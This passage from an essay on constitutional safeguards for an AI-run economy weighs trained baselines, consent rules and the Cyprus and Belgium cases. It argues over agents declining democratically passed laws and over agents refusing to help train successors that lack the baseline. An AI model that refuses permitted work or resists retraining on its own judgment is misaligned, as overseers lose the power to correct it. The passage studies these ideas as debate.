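A numerical limit would be more precise. If agents declined to help with any measure that cost an owner more than 20 per cent of a home's value, they would apply the tax rise but not the levy. They would also refuse to enforce the zoning rule, an ordinary planning law. They would apply ten successive tax rises that each took 5 per cent, although together these would take about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). If the same limit covered businesses, agents could not help close a coal mine that was poisoning a river.

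The best reply is that some cases are clear even when the boundary is vague. B could cover only uncompensated losses of more than half an asset's value over ten years, with an exception for preventing serious harm, and leave everything else to parliament and the courts. Governments would then learn to keep their takings just under half, and lawyers would argue about what counts as serious harm, but owners would know that nobody could use these agents to take nearly everything.

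### Removing the baseline by retraining

All this assumes that the agents still have the baseline B. A legislature that wants to end pensions could first order developers to train models that ignore B, and law-abiding developers would obey. It could then end the pensions, much as a legislature might repeal an entrenched rule by first repealing the requirement that protects it.

B could disappear without any order to remove it. Each new model starts without B unless its developer trains it in, and a developer might leave it out to save money, to please a customer or by mistake. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of losing B and a new one appears every year, the chance that B survives 50 years is about 36 per cent (0.98^50). A government also needs only one capable model that lacks B, and some rival developers may never have adopted B.

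The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two limits on Claude's use shows how strongly a state may object to a developer's influence. After the company refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon ordered its staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An internal memo cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

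Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the statute on supply-chain risks requires no bad motive. On that reasoning, the Pentagon could probably exclude a company that openly trained its models to honour B. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute covered subversion and deceit, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk being labelled a supply-chain risk too. Competitors therefore have a commercial reason not to train a baseline into their models.

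The ruling is limited evidence. It lets the Pentagon stop using Claude but doesn't order Anthropic to retrain it, and the original dispute was about contract terms. The ruling may also be overturned. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

A fixed, published baseline might worry a government less than a company's evolving principles. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the baseline had a date and a closed list, officials would know in advance what an agent would decline to do, provided they trusted the developer not to add to the list.

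Defenders can also point out that an order to retrain every model is hard to hide, so it would give people warning and time to object. B would be even harder to remove if AI agents did most of the developer's engineering and declined to help train a successor without it. But that would also make it hard for people to correct an injustice they discovered in B.

### Declining a law that voters want

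PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the Trump administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate US military policy. A baseline that covered pensions and property would invite a similar complaint from ordinary voters, that an AI company was dictating policy in those areas.

Suppose 70 per cent of voters, after a long public debate, back parties that promise to cut the largest pensions to pay for medical care, and human legislators write and pass the bill. The pension office once had 5,000 clerks, but now it has 50 and a workforce of AI agents. The agents all decline to apply the law because it conflicts with their fixed baseline, a document the voters may never have approved. Most of the cuts don't happen, even though nobody has struck down the law.

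Courts also block majorities, but judges hear both sides and explain their decisions, and a large enough majority can usually amend the constitution. Kolt and colleagues note that prosecutors and reviewing judges already have some choice over which laws to apply, though they think the design of AI systems raises new questions. One is scale, since a prosecutor who drops a case affects one defendant, while a refusal trained into AI systems affects every pension in the country at once.

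If voters adopted B in a referendum, the agents would be upholding one democratic decision against a later one, as judges do when they enforce a constitution. This defense works only if the later majority can lawfully change B. The agents also cannot easily tell whether people formed a majority on their own or AI persuasion produced it. An exception for genuine majorities would require a test of human consent, which is a different remedy from a fixed baseline.

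### Renewal dates and shorter lists

One compromise is to let B expire unless voters renew it, say every 20 years. The slave-trade clause shows the value of an end date, since Congress could ban the trade as soon as the protection ran out. Requiring renewal would also resolve most of Jefferson's objection.

Requiring renewal makes entitlements less secure, however. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success, B has a 66 per cent chance of lasting a century, because it needs four renewals (0.9^4). People would negotiate the first version while the economy still depended on their work, but it might not by the time they negotiated later ones. Anyone who wanted people's property would only have to block one renewal, and could save all their money and persuasion for that vote. Drafters could reverse the default, so that B continued unless voters ended it. That would protect people better,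 but Jefferson's complaint that repeal is harder than expiry would apply again.

Drafters could also shorten the list. B might protect the vote, access to courts, a home and the first $200,000 of each person's savings, and leave everything else to current law. Agents would then decline fewer laws, and governments would have less reason to order retraining. Protecting the same amount for everyone would make privilege harder to entrench.

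Even a small protected sum would help the retired woman with $1 million in a fund that earns 4 per cent. If she and her heirs spent nothing, the 5 per cent wealth tax would reduce the fund to about $300,000 in a century without B. If B protected the first $200,000 from the tax, about $883,000 would be left. But parliament could respond by raising the rate on the rest. At 20 per cent, the fund would shrink to about $238,000 over the same period.

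## Keeping changes to the law subject to human consent

Voters can stop a parliament from raising the tax on everything above a protected sum. The other remedy protects the voters' power to do this, rather than the sum itself. Under it, an AI agent would obey a new law, however harsh, if humans made it through a process they still control, and would not carry out a change to the law made in any other way.

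Such an agent would have helped free slaves once Congress and the states had voted for abolition, and it would apply a pension cut that 70 per cent of voters wanted. Nobody would have to list holdings or decide where taxation ends and expropriation begins. But humans could still lose their entitlements to other humans, as the Cherokees and the samurai did.

A legislature could still replace the process first and then pass whatever laws it liked. To prevent this, developers would have to train the agent to accept a new process only if humans approved it through the old one. This requirement is a fixed baseline with a single entry, and a developer could still retrain the agent to drop it.

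### Keeping AI systems out of the electorate

Denying AI systems the vote stops copies of a program from outvoting humans. American states have started with an earlier step, denying them legal personhood. Utah's 2024 statute, printed in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), forbids courts, the state legislature and local councils from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software and machines of any type from the meaning of "person" in its statutes, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 (FastDemocracy, 2025). The bill's sponsors pointed to attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

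In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost counts at least nine states whose legislatures have passed or considered such laws. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 to 2 in March, though Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. Rost objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or requires legislators to review the science. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If they do, permanently excluding them might one day look like the exclusion of Coloured voters from the Cape's common voters' roll after 1956.

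The laws have the opposite weakness as safeguards for humans, because they are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by simple majority. Utah's law bars the legislature from granting personhood to an AI, but the legislature can repeal that law.

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, a speech to scientists at the Vatican, opposed AI personhood because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to confront an entity without a face. He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. Denying AI personhood helps with his concern, which is who answers for a decision, but it does little about who shapes the law, since a company can use software that has no rights to draft bills and lobby.

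Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the private rights that Utah denies them, partly so that the law can deter them. An AI whose owner may switch it off or reprogram it at any time already faces those harms, so the threat of punishment adds almost no deterrence unless the AI also has property to lose. On this view, AI systems without these rights have no reason to preserve the legal order, because it offers them nothing.

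This objection is strongest for AI systems with goals of their own, since an agent that reliably follows the law needs no deterrent. It also concerns property and contracts more than votes, so a country could let AI systems trade and own property while humans kept every vote. Utah's statute rules out that compromise because it defines personhood to include the rights that companies have. AI systems with money but no vote could still lobby, as corporations do.

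### Human judges, delays and a second vote

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it helps judges research and interpret facts and law. A recital, which explains the Act but is not binding, adds that a human must still make the final decision. California required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by December 2025. Judges and staff must take reasonable steps to check the output, and must disclose when a document they give the public comes entirely from AI.

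These rules settle who is responsible for the judgment, but they don't limit how often a judge simply adopts a model's recommendation. A stricter rule would require judges to record a provisional decision before seeing any AI advice. Courts could then count how often judges reversed their decisions after seeing it.

A waiting period guards against majorities that last only as long as a campaign. Suppose 46 per cent of voters want to end a guaranteed income, and conversations with AI raise that to 54 per cent. In the persuasion experiments, roughly 40 per cent of the effect on opinion survived a month. If support fades at the same rate and the law requires a second vote a month later, support will by then have fallen to

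46 + 0.4 × 8 = 49.2 per cent

and the guarantee survives. A well-funded campaign would of course keep going until the second vote.

Lawmakers could also give the last word to a panel of citizens chosen by lot. Ireland has used such a panel to advise. Its 99 members spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the constitution's abortion ban, and in 2018 voters removed the ban by 66 per cent to 34. Lobbyists can't spend years cultivating the members of such a panel, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. But members who are new to a subject depend heavily on their advisers, so someone has to decide whether those advisers may include AI.

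The British government wants an international commitment to human control of AI. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
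- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four guardrails deals with who makes the law. An agent drafting a minister's bill to end pensions would satisfy the first guardrail if the minister could interrupt it at any moment. The Compact would still support a consent rule, because a human vote means little if nobody can correct the agents that carry it out. The Compact is only a proposal so far. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is seeking international agreement before it introduces an AI law, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China.

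### Cyprus, 1960 to 1964

Humans as a group could also hold a veto over changes to their rights, such as the right to vote or own property. The veto would be redundant while every legislator is human, but it would matter if AI systems ever gained votes or seats. Cyprus tried group vetoes, unamendable articles and foreign guarantors together.

When Cyprus became independent of Britain in August 1960, about 78 per cent of its people were Greek Cypriots and 18 per cent Turkish Cypriots, according to Politis in *Cyprus' Bloody Christmas*. Papastylianos explains in *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963* that Greek Cypriots had revolted against Britain to achieve union with Greece. They got a separate state instead, under a settlement that Greece, Turkey and Britain had negotiated and Cypriots never voted on.

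Greek Cypriots elected Archbishop Makarios president and Turkish Cypriots elected Fazıl Küçük vice-president, and each leader could veto laws on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish Cypriot members of the House, so eight of the 15 Turkish Cypriots could block a tax that all 35 Greek Cypriots supported. The constitution also reserved 30 per cent of civil service posts and 40 per cent of the army for Turkish Cypriots, as Time's *MAKARIOS OF CYPRUS* reported. Nobody could amend the constitution's basic articles, which Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed by treaty. Each of the three countries reserved the right to act alone if they could not act together.

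The vetoes soon stopped ordinary government. Makarios wanted an army of mixed units and Küçük wanted separate ones, so Cyprus had no army. Turkish Cypriot members blocked income tax legislation, partly to make the government fill the civil service quota and set up the separate town councils provided for in the constitution. In April 1963 the constitutional court, which had a neutral German president and one judge from each community, ruled against both sides' measures on the towns. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, an account from one party to the dispute, the court's president then resigned because Makarios had declared he would not comply.

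On 30 November Makarios proposed 13 amendments, saying that parts of the constitution "threatened to paralyze the State machinery" (quoted in Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*). According to UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping mission, the amendments would, among other things, have abolished the vetoes and separate majorities, merged the town councils and cut the Turkish Cypriot share of public posts. Some of the articles he wanted to change were unamendable. Turkey rejected the plan on 16 December. Five days later, fighting began between the two communities, both of which had armed groups. Turkish Cypriots left the government and parliament, though it is still disputed whether they withdrew or Greek Cypriots drove them out.

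In July 1964 the remaining members passed a statute merging the two highest courts, although this conflicted with unamendable articles. That November the new Supreme Court upheld the statute, reasoning that necessity allowed the state to keep functioning without the members whose agreement it normally needed. Varnava (2015) treats the changes of 1964 to 1967 as implementing Makarios's 13 points. An AI agent that followed the highest court would have accepted the statute, while one trained to insist on both communities' consent would have rejected every new tax law for as long as the Turkish Cypriot seats were empty.

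*The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown* traces the crisis to each side's belief that the other was violating the constitution to defeat them. Each side then used that belief to justify its own arbitrary acts. The constitution's design made this suspicion likely. The vetoes covered taxes that the government needed every year, so either side could block routine business to win concessions, and nobody could lawfully amend the articles that caused the trouble. Most Greek Cypriots had also never wanted the state.

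The guarantors didn't help, because two of them backed opposite sides and the third mainly cared about its military bases. In 1974, after Greece's military rulers supported a coup in Cyprus, Turkey cited the guarantee when it invaded, and the island is still divided. Humans with a group veto would have no outside state to call on, so they would have to rely on the AI workforce itself, trained to honour the veto.

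### Why Belgium's safeguards have lasted

Belgium has divided its national parliament into a Dutch and a French language group since 1970. Laws on the most sensitive subjects, such as the borders of the language areas, need a majority in each group and two-thirds of all votes. A group's only protection against most other bills is an "alarm bell". If three-quarters of its members sign a motion saying that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends the bill. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, leaving aside the prime minister, then has 30 days to respond. By 2010 the groups had used the alarm bell only twice.

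The system is slow, and after the 2010 election politicians took 541 days to form a government. But a Belgian minority can usually only delay an ordinary tax it dislikes, whereas a Cypriot minority could block it. Belgians have also amended their arrangement repeatedly, moving disputed powers to regional governments. Cyprus's unamendable articles would not have allowed this.

The protection is also mutual. French speakers are a minority in Belgium and Dutch speakers are a minority in Brussels, so both groups would lose something if the rules collapsed. Greek Cypriots had no comparable reason to value the vetoes. AI systems without entitlements of their own would be in the same position, which is another argument for the limited private rights that Salib and Goldstein want.

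### Consent that AI has shaped

All these procedures count human votes, but an AI may persuade people to vote a certain way. A decision is captured if humans formally make it but somebody else effectively determines the result.

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, plans to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate any state law if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. Two-thirds of both houses would have to approve the amendment before it went to voters. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), Krell would still let legislators use AI for research and summaries, but she did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decision-making. Legislators already adopt lobbyists' drafts almost unchanged, and those laws are valid. If relying on a chatbot made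 a law void, anyone who lost money under a statute would have reason to search its sponsors' chat logs for grounds to challenge it.

Newspapers, parties and neighbours have always influenced voters, so a requirement of uninfluenced consent cannot exclude all influence. Someone convinced by a true argument has decided freely even if software supplied it. Consent is more doubtful when the adviser lied, concealed an alternative or stood to gain.

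English contract law offers a model. If someone relies on an adviser and then makes a deal with them that is hard to explain, courts presume undue influence. The adviser must then show that the other person decided freely, usually with evidence that they received independent advice. Since a 2001 ruling by Britain's highest court at the time, a bank that takes a wife's share of the home as security for her husband's business debts must take steps to ensure that a solicitor has explained the risks to her.

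A similar presumption could apply to a law that takes something from humans if lawmakers or voters relied on an AI whose developer or owner benefits from it. The law's supporters would have to show that those lawmakers or voters also had advice from human experts or a rival company's model, and time to use it, but nobody would have to prove what had changed a voter's mind.

A government could also measure the influence. Before a referendum on ending pensions, it could randomly select two panels of 500 citizens, one advised by the AI system most voters use and the other only by human experts. Suppose 62 per cent of the AI-advised panel and 44 per cent of the other back the change. That 18-point gap is about three times what chance could easily produce. It wouldn't prove manipulation, since the AI might have explained the subject better. The comparison would also miss any influence that years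 of everyday use had already had on both panels. Covert persuasion of that kind had almost no effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but the experiment lasted only eight weeks.

An AI agent should probably not decide for itself whether a vote was captured. That would give it a veto over every election, and it could block a result that conflicted with its goals by claiming that the voters had been deceived. A human court could make that judgment instead, and the agent would check only that humans cast the votes, the waiting period had passed and the court had certified the result. But a government that controlled the court would pass every check, and it could abolish a court that refused to certify, much as southern Africa's leaders suspended their regional tribunal.

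Because no test at the time of the vote is reliable, being able to reverse a decision later is valuable. People who learn that an AI misled them can repeal the law if they still have votes and courts. Designers could therefore train agents to carry out any properly certified law except one that takes away humans' power to repeal it. These agents would refuse to help abolish elections, however large the majority that approved it, but would collect the 5 per cent wealth tax. If voters repealed that tax after a century, repeal alone would not return what the state had already collected from the retired woman's family.
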